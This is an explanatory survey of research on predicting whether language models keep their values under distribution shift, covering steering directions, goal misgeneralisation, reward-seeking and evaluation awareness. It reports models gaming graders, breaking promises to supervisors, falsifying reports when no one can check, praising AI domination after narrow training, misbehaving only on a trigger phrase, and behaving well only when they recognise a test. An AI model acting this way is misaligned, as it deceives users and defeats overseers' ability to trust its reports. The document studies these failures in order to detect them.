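One type of attention head always gives more weight to positions where closing brackets are ahead. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as the explanation predicts. The other type, called sign-matching, switches its preference according to whether closing brackets are ahead at the end of the string. Networks with sign-matching heads followed the rule *more* after the ablation. The presence of these heads indicated that a network had learned the rule, but their attention interfered with it. Disabling one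 head at a time gave the same pattern.

This result depends on how the heads behaved on shifted strings. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only behaviour a forecaster could observe, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. On shifted strings, a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured positions where closing brackets were ahead. A head's role can therefore change with the data, which makes any description based on familiar inputs less certain.

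Ablation's effect on familiar data was also a poor guide to its effect elsewhere. Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but often had large effects on shifted ones, and the two effects correlated at just 0.24. The researchers suspect that backup circuits compensate on familiar data but become unreliable under shift. When the predictive heads in the question-forming networks were disabled, the networks' use of the correct rule changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers describe the bracket result as proof that a pattern can predict a rule while working against it, not as a general finding.

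### Causal variables or reliable correlates

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably indicate how it will behave. Li and colleagues reply that some causal experiments mislead, and that other sciences often make good predictions from correlations. Geneticists, for example, have linked red hair to people's tolerance of painkillers. Li and colleagues therefore consider an internal pattern useful if it predicts behaviour, whether or not it causes that behaviour.

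The two sets of results are compatible because Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are right, while Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many models has learned. Flattening all of a network's attention is also a much blunter intervention than replacing one variable with a value it takes on another input, so the bracket experiment doesn't show that a well-located causal variable would give misleading predictions.

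A correlate's main weakness is that someone has to establish that it is reliable. Li and colleagues could check theirs because they could test all of their networks on the shifted strings. They also compared predictors on networks left out of the fitting:

| Predictor of the nesting rule | AUC, familiar training settings | AUC, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
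| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When the new networks had the same mix of depths and weight decays as the old ones, the training settings predicted the rule best, so there was no need to look inside the networks. For a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the fitted data, the settings were almost useless, while the internal evidence lost only part of its value. Projecting from one AI model to its successor usually involves new training settings, so this result favours internal evidence over knowledge of how developers trained earlier models. It also shows that an internal correlate becomes less reliable as models change.

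The attention pattern presumably predicts the behaviour because learning the nesting rule tends to produce both. A forecaster who relies on the pattern therefore assumes that training will keep linking the two. This may be reasonable for another small bracket network. But for values, nobody has a set of models whose behaviour in the target situations is known, so nobody can check whether a correlate predicts behaviour there.

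Extrapolating from a causal variable takes fewer assumptions than extrapolating from a correlate, because the behaviour depends directly on the causal variable. But measuring its effect only on familiar inputs isn't enough, as the low correlation between the two ablation effects shows. A correlate that has held across many models and kinds of shift could justify a forecast modestly beyond the tested range. A projection to the target situations needs causal variables whose effects researchers have tested under shift. Correlates can help researchers decide where to look for those variables.

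Some researchers are trying to predict robustness from a network's weights alone. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) ranks networks by comparing the circuits they use for each category of input in different domains. It proves that a network with perfect accuracy under shift must use the same circuit for a given category in every domain, and a different circuit for each category. It does not prove the converse, so a network that meets these conditions could still fail.

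These methods are much less developed for realistic tasks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting failures of generalisation a significant challenge for current methods. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve altered versions. In early trials on a model with 8 billion weights, an ordinary probe was right 58% of the time and a confidence-based method 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither used a causal variable, because nobody has a high-level model of how such a system solves olympiad problems.

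### Directions for values and character

Nobody has a complete high-level model of honesty or kindness in a language model. Most research on values and character involves searching for directions in the activations that correlate with a value or trait, then adding them to the activations (called steering) to see whether behaviour changes.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, did this for the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and security. They collected models' answers to 26,334 real user queries, had GPT-4o-mini sort the answers by whether they expressed a value, and calculated

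v = average activations when the answer expresses the value − average activations when it doesn't.

Adding a multiple of v while the model writes should then make it express the value more. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, this raised scores on Schwartz's questionnaire by an average of 1.9 points on a six-point scale. Directions found in English also worked in four other languages. The directions also influenced choices. In text adventure games that test ethical behaviour, the power direction increased power-seeking and rule-breaking, and the benevolence direction reduced both.

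The researchers also extracted directions from answers in which the prompt told the model to prioritise the value. These partly overlapped with the directions from unprompted answers. After the researchers removed the overlap, the prompted directions still raised English questionnaire scores by 1.3 points, while the unprompted ones raised them by only 0.2. The part specific to prompted values seemed to be a general tendency to follow instructions, which also helped the model comply in a translation task. A model may act on a value partly because of its training and partly because it has been told to. If the coding assistant's test prompts ask for honest reports, its curve could partly measure obedience and might not apply once the instructions change.

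*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) points out that a direction doesn't show which parts of the network produce it. It sorts individual neurons (single units within a layer) into those that support a value, those that oppose it and those that do neither. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) found that fewer than 0.4% of neurons were related to values, and that editing more of them shifted value scores further. The study used randomly chosen neurons as a control, which matters because changing enough of any network will change its answers.

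Studies disagree about how values relate inside models. Han and colleagues found that their value directions roughly reproduced Schwartz's arrangement, in which similar values are close together and conflicting ones lie opposite. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) inferred a graph of causal relations among values from models' answers. The graph differed from Schwartz's theory, and it predicted how steering one value would affect others better than a graph based on that theory did. Since changing one value often changes others, a causal model of honesty alone would probably leave out important influences.

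Research on character includes a clear case of a direction that predicts a trait well but controls it poorly. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then found directions that matched the scores for five traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. The directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait. Steering along the extraversion direction changed which statements the model chose from a fixed list, but not when the prompt described an extroverted character. The steering also had little visible effect on open-ended answers.

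Other steering directions may work better. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) reports reliable, almost linear control of the same five traits, so one set of weak results doesn't show that a trait has no usable direction. The prompt's ability to override steering still makes projecting a curve risky, because a long task can fill the prompt with untested material.

### A map of the assistant's character

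Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in activation space that represents the helpful assistant character developers train models to play. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The resulting activations differed mainly in how closely the role resembled the assistant. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations in the model's default character minus the average across the roles. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to claim to be someone else.

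Models stayed near the assistant end during simulated conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model about its nature. A model's position depended mostly on the latest user message. A value-robustness curve needs this type of information, which connects a measurable internal quantity to particular kinds of situation.

However, the axis is only a rough guide to values. Being far from the assistant character makes bad behaviour possible but doesn't determine whether it happens. Position on the axis had a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gave more harmful answers.

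Lu and colleagues also intervened on the axis. Whenever a model's position h · v fell below a normal value τ, they moved it back:

h(new) = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

In two of the models, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in tests that assigned the model a harmful role, without lowering scores on tests of ability. The axis is therefore one cause of those answers, but roughly 40% of them remained, so there must be others.

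### When the behaviour is a value

Most of these experiments on values and character add or amplify a direction. They don't show whether the model's good behaviour normally depends on that direction, or what makes the model activate it in some situations and not others. A mechanism like the one for price tags would include both.

There, researchers could derive the high-level model from the task's definition. A value has no definition that settles every case, so someone has to propose what the model should respond to and have a judge decide whether it did. The scoring method affected the results even in the Harry Potter task, which is the closest of the five to a value because the right behaviour is to withhold information. On familiar inputs, counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.92 when the researchers checked whether each answer revealed the forbidden information, but only 0.73 when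 they used the probabilities of the answer's first words.

The shifts were also easier to define, because Huang and colleagues changed only things that were irrelevant to the right answer. In a novel situation, it may be unclear which differences are irrelevant to a value. For example, a mechanism that makes the assistant report every failed step would produce honest behaviour in ordinary coding, but might need to change if a full report would reveal someone's private data.

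For some values, a causal test is still possible. Suppose the coding assistant has a variable F for whether a step failed and another, C, for whether the user could notice. Under the intended mechanism, the assistant admits a failure whenever F is true, while under a rival mechanism it does so only if C is also true. If users could notice every failure in the tests, the two mechanisms would produce identical curves.

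Researchers could plant failures, so that they know the truth about F, and locate C by its effect on the assistant's answer to a separate question, such as whether the user would notice the problem. They could then take a task with an obvious failure and replace its value of C with the value from a task with a hidden failure. If the assistant stopped admitting the failure, and the researchers could rule out that the change had acted through a pathway the assistant doesn't normally use, they would have reason to expect dishonesty wherever users can't check the work. If it still admitted the failure, the evidence for honesty would be weaker, because the assistant might use another copy of C when it writes its reports, or a backup circuit might have compensated for the change.

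## Finding the causes of value failure

A coding assistant's false report could have several causes, and the rate of false reports would change with the situation differently for each. If the assistant overlooked a failed step because the error message had an unfamiliar format, false reports should become more common as formats get stranger. If it is honest only when it expects someone to check, the format would make no difference, and the rate could stay near zero in every test, then jump when the checking stopped. An evaluator who knows only the overall rate can't tell which curve to expect.

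### One false report, five possible causes

The table lists five causes of value failure. To test for most of them, an evaluator repeats a task in which the assistant made a false report, with the change in the second column, and checks whether the assistant still makes the false report. For evaluation awareness, the evaluator instead repeats a test in which the assistant reported honestly, and checks whether the change leads it to make false reports.

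| Cause | Change that tests for it | Shift that triggers it | Usual shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise the value in an unfamiliar form | Restate the situation in familiar terms | Unfamiliar wording, formats or subjects | Gradual decline |
| A proxy goal separates from the intended one | Make the two goals favour the same action again | Situations where the goals favour different actions | Follows the share of such situations |
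| The model pursues reward or the grader's approval | Change what the model believes the grader rewards | A grader that is absent, mistaken or powerless | Sudden drop |
| Narrow training has changed the model's character | Reverse the training, or suppress the internal pattern it strengthened | Further training | The whole curve moves down |
| Good conduct depends on evaluation awareness | Remove the signs of a test, or the model's representation of them | Real use | A gap between tests and real use |

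A curve can decline gradually even if the assistant's behavior on each task changes suddenly. Each task may have its own breaking point, beyond which the assistant stops being honest, and R(s) is then the share of tasks whose breaking point lies beyond s. R(s) declines smoothly if the breaking points are spread out, but if they all depend on one fact, such as whether a person will read the report, it stays flat until that fact changes. Tests therefore tend to reveal some failures when the causes depend on details of individual tasks, but may reveal none when the cause depends on something all the tests share.

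### Removing a suspected cause

An evaluator can test whether a factor was necessary for a failure by changing it and repeating the task. The evaluator has to run each version many times and compare the failure rates. The change must also leave other relevant factors alone. For example, restating an error message might make the assistant more honest just by drawing attention to the message, so a fair comparison would make the original message equally prominent.

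Removing one cause at a time can give the wrong answer when causes overlap. Suppose the assistant makes false reports in 40% of a set of tasks with planted failures, and an evaluator tries two changes separately and together:

| | Original error messages | Messages restated plainly |
|---|---|---|
| Original belief about the grader | 40% | 38% |
| Taught that the grader rewards honesty | 12% | 2% |

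Restating the messages on its own lowers the rate of false reports by only two points, but once the assistant no longer expects a reward for claiming success, restating them lowers the rate from 12% to 2%. Unfamiliar messages can therefore cause false reports in 10% of the tasks. In four-fifths of those tasks, the pursuit of reward would have caused one anyway, just as the faster failure hid the slower one in the hot component tests. The 2% of tasks that still have false reports after both changes must have another cause.

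### Values in an unfamiliar form

A model may apply a value reliably in ordinary language but fail to detect that the value is relevant when the situation looks different. This seems to have happened with GPT-4.1 mini in Li, Sovrano and colleagues' study, because it responded harmfully far more often to rewritten requests even though it could evidently still read them.

When a model refuses a harmful request but complies with a rewritten version, it may have failed to represent the rewritten request as harmful, or it may have represented the harm without this leading to a refusal. Researchers could separate these explanations with an interchange intervention, in which they find the model's internal variable for harmfulness in the plain version and copy its value into the rewritten version. If the model then refused, the problem would lie in recognition, and if it still complied, the problem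 would probably lie in a later step. Researchers would also need to copy in the value from a harmless request to check that the swap doesn't cause refusals by itself.

This cause usually acts gradually, because some requests become unrecognisable sooner than others. It is also the easiest of the five to test for, because evaluators can produce many unfamiliar versions of situations whose right answer they know. Passing them all is evidence that a model is robust to similar changes. The evidence is weaker for harms that no human has described, since those have no familiar version to rewrite or compare with.

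### A proxy goal that separates from the intended one

In the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game using reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a system's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to go right, and nothing in training had distinguished that goal from the intended one of reaching the coin.

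Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when training leaves such a proxy goal uncorrected. Their example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is the proxy goal. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing situations, because a mouse that pursues the proxy perfectly may do badly there by the intended goal. Four quantities matter:

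- α is the share of distinguishing situations in training.
- β is their share in deployment.
- C is the least that perfect pursuit of the proxy can cost in such a situation, on a scale where total reward runs from 0 to 1.
- ε is how far below the best possible average score training may stop.

Their first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, some system that training would accept will pursue the proxy perfectly in deployment and score more than β × C below the best possible there. Suppose training stops within 0.005 of the best score, and 0.1% of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training may never correct it. If 90% of the deployment mazes have the cheese away from the corner and C is 0.8, the mouse loses more than 0.72 on average. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

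A proxy goal causes failures only in situations where it and the intended goal favour different actions. The curve falls gradually if such situations become gradually more common, and suddenly if a single change makes the goals favour different actions everywhere. A random sample of 1,000 training mazes would include about one where the goals favour different actions, so success in all 1,000 would be almost no evidence about the mouse's goal. Three hundred successes in mazes where the goals differ in this way would be strong evidence against the corner goal, but not against a goal like "go to anything yellow", which would have to be tested in different mazes.

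Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training each version of the system on situations that an adversary picks to maximise regret, the gap between the system's score and the best achievable one. If the mouse ignores the cheese, for example, the adversary moves the cheese to where ignoring it causes the most regret. The researchers prove that a system within ε of the best possible result against this adversary also scores at most ε below the best achievable under any mixture of the available situations. In simple simulated mazes, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training, but they sometimes failed.

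The guarantee holds only if developers can train in the distinguishing situations and the reward there correctly favours the intended goal. Both assumptions are reasonable for mazes, but they fail for target situations that nobody can stage or judge.

### Predicting a goal from training history

If evaluators can't test every possible proxy, it would help to know which ones training is likely to produce. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from the sequence of tasks it had trained on.

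Brown and Young trained 298 small networks, or agents, to navigate mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in sequence, with 3 million steps for each goal. Some mazes contained a distractor, an object that earned nothing. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze, including colours and shapes that had never been goals, and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs, with 100 attempts at each pair.

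The agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent, although nothing in training required this. For each of the 108 agents trained without distractors, Brown and Young used the agent's preferences in some of the pairs to give every object a score. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This figure measures how consistent the preferences were, not how well training history predicted them.

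Shape affected the agents' choices more than colour did. The agents also kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

To predict preferences from training history, Brown and Young simulated how each feature's value would change during training. Let w be a list of ten numbers, one for each feature, φ a list that marks which features an object has, and S a table that describes how quickly the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. The agent's value for an object is v = φ · Sw. Training on a goal raises v for that goal towards a fixed target, 1/τ. If training reaches the target, the new values are

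w(new) = w(old) + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ.

If every feature is equally easy to learn and the network never confuses them, S drops out, and training simply divides the shortfall 1/τ − v equally between the goal's colour and its shape. With a target of 4, an agent that trains on a red cross and then on a red ring develops these values:

| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
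| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After training on a red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The red ring was already worth 2 after the first stage because it was red, so the second stage had to add only 2 more. The agent therefore values crosses above rings, although rings were its latest goal. Given a blue cross and a blue ring, it would go to the cross in 73% of the attempts in which it reached either. Tests that use only red rings would not reveal this preference.

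In all four of Brown and Young's comparisons, the method predicted the agents' choices better than random guessing and four variants of it. In one, they fitted the method only to agents with a single training stage, and it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. In another, it carried over from training without distractors to training with them. A variant that considered only the last stage did worse, so the earlier goal mattered. A variant that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full method, which suggests that order explains only a small part of the differences.

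The result is encouraging because unfamiliar training settings were almost useless for predicting the rules of bracket networks. Brown and Young made better predictions for new kinds of training by modeling how learning changes preferences. But they used one type of network and one training method, trained each agent only once, and assumed that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Honesty may not break down into parts like this, and nobody has a comparable list of the features that a language model's training rewarded.

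### Pursuit of reward

Some models might learn to treat the grader's approval as a goal in itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a program that scores training attempts, a judge used in an evaluation or a monitor in real use.

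Reward hacking, which differs from reward-seeking, means getting a high score by cheating, for example by writing the expected test answers into the code. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes such behaviour as routine in current systems. A model might cheat out of a narrow habit without representing the grader at all, and a reward-seeker might behave perfectly as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

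Reward-seeking is also a proxy goal, but ordinary training may be unable to correct it. Adding mazes with the cheese elsewhere penalises a mouse that always goes to the corner. But a model that correctly anticipates the grader scores well in every situation developers add, because the grader scores those too.

Højmark and colleagues looked for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and used them to train two copies of the same model on opposite claims. In one experiment, the first copy learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy learned the reverse. They used training because a capable model might have disbelieved the same claims in a prompt or recognised a test.

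The opposing party is necessary because of what happened in early trials without one. Models that learned that one party preferred a certain style of code often inferred that other parties would want it as well. When two parties disagree, a model can't satisfy both. For any behaviour f, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the preferences are reversed.

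They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then found that it couldn't complete its coding task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
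|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be quite honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Its 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, as one would expect if it already assumed that completion would be rewarded. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave the same pattern.

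The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, at four stages of the run. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, while its choices between those other parties changed comparatively little. This pattern makes it less likely that later versions were just better at remembering documents. However, the increase in siding with the grader was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests.

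To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models trained to have a known tendency. After Redwood Research trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards, the model's average grader gap on one coding preference rose from 33 points to 86. For a more weakly trained model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

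The o3 results don't give the rate of reward-seeking in any released model, and they may not apply to other training runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model, so it is weak evidence about larger ones, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

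### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers often train models on many kinds of task so that good behaviour will generalise, but this could also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, and seeking reward is one of them.

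Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has three strategies: a default (weight 1), a trick for one kind of task (weight 0.01), and a habit of working out what the grader wants (weight 0.0001). The model uses each strategy in proportion to its weight. Each training round in which a strategy beats the default multiplies that strategy's weight by 1.01.

| 1,000 rounds of training | Weight of the trick | Weight of grader reasoning | Share of tasks that use grader reasoning |
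|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of task | 210 | 2.1 | 1% |
| Ten kinds of task, each with its own trick | 0.027 | 2.1 | 67% |

With ten kinds of task, each trick improves in only 100 of the 1,000 rounds, while reasoning about the grader improves in all of them. The essay *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate.

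However, sincerely trying to do what the user wants also works across many environments, as do general reasoning skills, so variety doesn't favour reward-seeking over every alternative. Variety matters more when graders make mistakes, because a model that anticipates those mistakes will score higher than one that does what its developers intended.

The calculation also leaves out the fact that training can only reinforce what a model actually does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for one common training method, in which the gain in a behaviour's log-weight from each batch of attempts is

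Δθ = κη × π × Ā.

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how much higher those attempts score on average than other attempts, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour in 10% of attempts with an advantage of 0.5 gains 50 times as much per batch as one in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 0.1. The developers found that prevalence before reinforcement learning helped predict how behaviours would change, and that adding the reward advantage improved the predictions. For successor projections, this means that two models with equally honest reports before reinforcement learning could differ greatly in honesty afterwards if one model's grader rewards false claims of success.

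### When reward-seeking would fail

Reward-seeking switches on or off with the model's beliefs about the grader, and doesn't depend directly on how difficult or unfamiliar the task is. Højmark and colleagues expect it to cause failures where oversight is absent, flawed, or no longer has power over the model. Why the model seeks reward affects which of these conditions matter. A model that wants approval for its own sake might keep seeking it wherever it imagines a grader, while one that seeks approval to avoid retraining has no reason to continue once retraining is impossible. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks, so a grader gap alone isn't enough to determine when a model would fail.

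Passing honesty tests is almost no evidence against reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model will also pass if it predicts that the evaluator will reward honesty. A small grader gap is better evidence, but only for the kinds of task tested and only if the model learned what the documents say.

Researchers can also try to remove the cause from the model itself. In Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a monitor flagged reward hacks during training. The researchers confined the resulting changes to a separate set of weights, which they deleted after training. This could prevent even hacks the monitor couldn't detect, while the models still learned the intended task. The detected and undetected hacks therefore seem to have depended on some of the same weights. The experiments concerned hacking in small models with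 simple monitors, so they don't establish that a general pursuit of reward could be deleted the same way.

### A change of character

Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI domination of humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect didn't occur when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Since both versions learned to write insecure code, the difference seems to come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

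Reward hacking can have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. Telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable partly prevents this, because the rewarded action no longer conflicts with the instructions. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* attributes the general problem to underspecification. Training constrains a model's actions more than its motives, so the same rewarded action can strengthen quite different characters.

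Good behaviour can also generalise. Researchers at OpenAI added a small amount of training in beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, to a model's ordinary training. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and improved on dozens of separate tests of reward hacking, deception and harmful advice.

If narrow training changes many unrelated behaviours at once, that is evidence that it changed the model's character. Looking inside the model can strengthen this evidence. In a 2025 study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared activations before and after such training and found a pattern associated with a toxic character. Amplifying the pattern made a normal model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was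 also enough to restore the model's alignment.

A change of this kind lowers the whole value-robustness curve, including the part near s = 0, so broad tests on ordinary prompts have a good chance of detecting it. Clean results are therefore more informative here than for reward-seeking. The exception is a change that depends on a trigger. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared, and it gave misaligned answers only with that phrase, so tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

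No new change of character can occur in a projection for the same model, because the weights are fixed. A projection for a successor has to allow for one, even if the previous model had good results, because each new round of training could include a narrow task with unexpected effects.

### Conduct that depends on evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness becomes a cause of value failure when a model's good conduct depends on it. A model may also recognise a test and behave exactly as it would elsewhere, just as a careful driver may notice a police car without slowing down.

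Højmark and colleagues summarise related evidence from 2026 in two of Anthropic's system cards, which report the company's tests of its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. For Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit for reward from harder ones, and more clearly as training went on. When researchers steered the activations away from the model's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

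The steering result matters most because it shows that the representation affected behaviour. It doesn't show how the model would act in real use, since a model can represent a grader without concluding that it is being tested. The lower reward is also ambiguous, because the model may have stopped tailoring its work to the grader or the steering may have made it less capable. Researchers would need to check its performance on tasks where knowing about the grader gives no advantage.

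Evaluation awareness can distort even tests for reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues used a prompt stating that the grader and the users had conflicting preferences. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote its code the way the users preferred. An evaluator who looked only at the code would have counted this as loyalty to users.

The size of the resulting error depends on how often the model recognises tests. If it does so in a share a of cases, its measured value robustness is

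R = a × R(aware) + (1 − a) × R(unaware).

Suppose the coding assistant reports honestly in 99% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 80% of the rest. If it classifies 90% of the tests correctly, the evaluator measures 97.1% honesty. If it mistakes only 1% of real tasks for tests, it reports honestly in 80.2% of real tasks. Harder tests could make the curve rise if they look more artificial and are therefore easier to recognise.

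The gap is between tests and real use, so it can be large even when the tasks are equally difficult. A curve measured entirely by testing may not show it at all. An absence of failures is the weakest evidence about this cause when the model recognises nearly every test, because R(unaware) then has almost no effect on the result.

Evaluators could estimate R(unaware) by building tests from real tasks or by suppressing the model's representation of being tested. If the assistant's honesty fell from 97% to 80% after the suppression while its coding skill stayed the same, its good conduct would appear to depend on recognising the test. Suppressing random patterns of the same strength would help rule out general damage as the cause. If honesty didn't fall, the assistant might still have recognised the tests through a second representation the evaluators hadn't found.

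## Testing whether the mechanism stays the same under shift

Suppose researchers have found an internal variable that makes the coding assistant admit failed steps. They found it in tasks they could stage and judge, so they don't yet know whether it works the same way in longer or stranger tasks. Statisticians have defined exactly what it means for a relation to stay the same, and their definition suggests experiments that could show where the assistant's mechanism breaks.

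### What invariance means

Let V be the causal variable, Y the output, and e the environment, meaning a set of situations that share some condition, such as taking two days. The output's dependence on V is invariant if

P(Y | V, e) = P(Y | V) for every environment e.

Once we know V, we learn nothing more about the output from knowing the environment. V can still vary across environments. If steps fail more often in long tasks, for example, the assistant will admit more failures there, but the relation between V and the output is invariant as long as the assistant admits the same share of the failures it registers.

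Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, show that the relation between V and Y is invariant if V includes all the direct causes of Y, no hidden factor interferes, and the change of environment doesn't act on Y itself. They use this to search for causes, keeping only the sets of variables whose relation to Y looks the same in every environment. In one example, a gene's activity varied more in experiments that disabled other genes than in ordinary cells. Once they accounted for the activity of one other gene, they found no significant difference between the experiments and the ordinary cells.

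A relation that leaves out a cause will usually change across environments. Suppose the assistant admits 98% of the failures that users could notice and 50% of those they couldn't. It then admits 93% of all failures when a tenth are hidden, but 74% when half are. The relation between failure and admission becomes invariant only once V also includes whether the user could notice. This invariant mechanism is still a bad one, since the assistant is less honest about hidden failures in every environment.

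An environment can also affect the output directly. A customer might instruct the assistant to mention only completed steps, which could change its reports even if it registers failures as before. Researchers would have to treat the instruction as another cause and test its effect.

A variable that only correlates with the behaviour can satisfy the definition in every tested environment, so researchers also need the interventional version, which requires P(Y | do(V := v), e) to be the same for every environment e. If changing V from "failed" to "succeeded" cuts the rate of admissions by 80 percentage points in ten-minute tasks, it should do the same in two-day tasks.

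### Where the mechanism can break

The situation has to set V, and V has to affect the output. Either link can fail, and the model may also start to represent V in a different place, where the researchers' tools no longer find it. Each problem has its own test:

| Problem | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents V elsewhere | Train a new probe on the shifted cases and compare it with the old one | The new probe works and the old one doesn't |
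| The situation no longer sets V correctly | Copy in the correct value of V from a familiar case | The output becomes correct |
| The output no longer follows V | Swap V's value within the shifted cases | The output changes less than it did in familiar cases |

The probe comparison should come before the two interventions. Otherwise, an intervention might have no effect only because it changed the wrong place.

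Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a clear case of a changed location. They looked for directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that separate true statements from false ones. A probe trained on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, where guessing gives 0.5. A new probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The model still separated true statements from false ones, but along a different direction, so anyone relying on the old probe would have wrongly concluded that the model could barely separate them.

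Even an instruction can change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a simple factual statement was correct, the direction was almost at right angles to the one they found when they presented the statement alone. With this instruction, a probe trained on sums with three operations scored only 0.59 on those same sums. The information may have been missing, or the model may have stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

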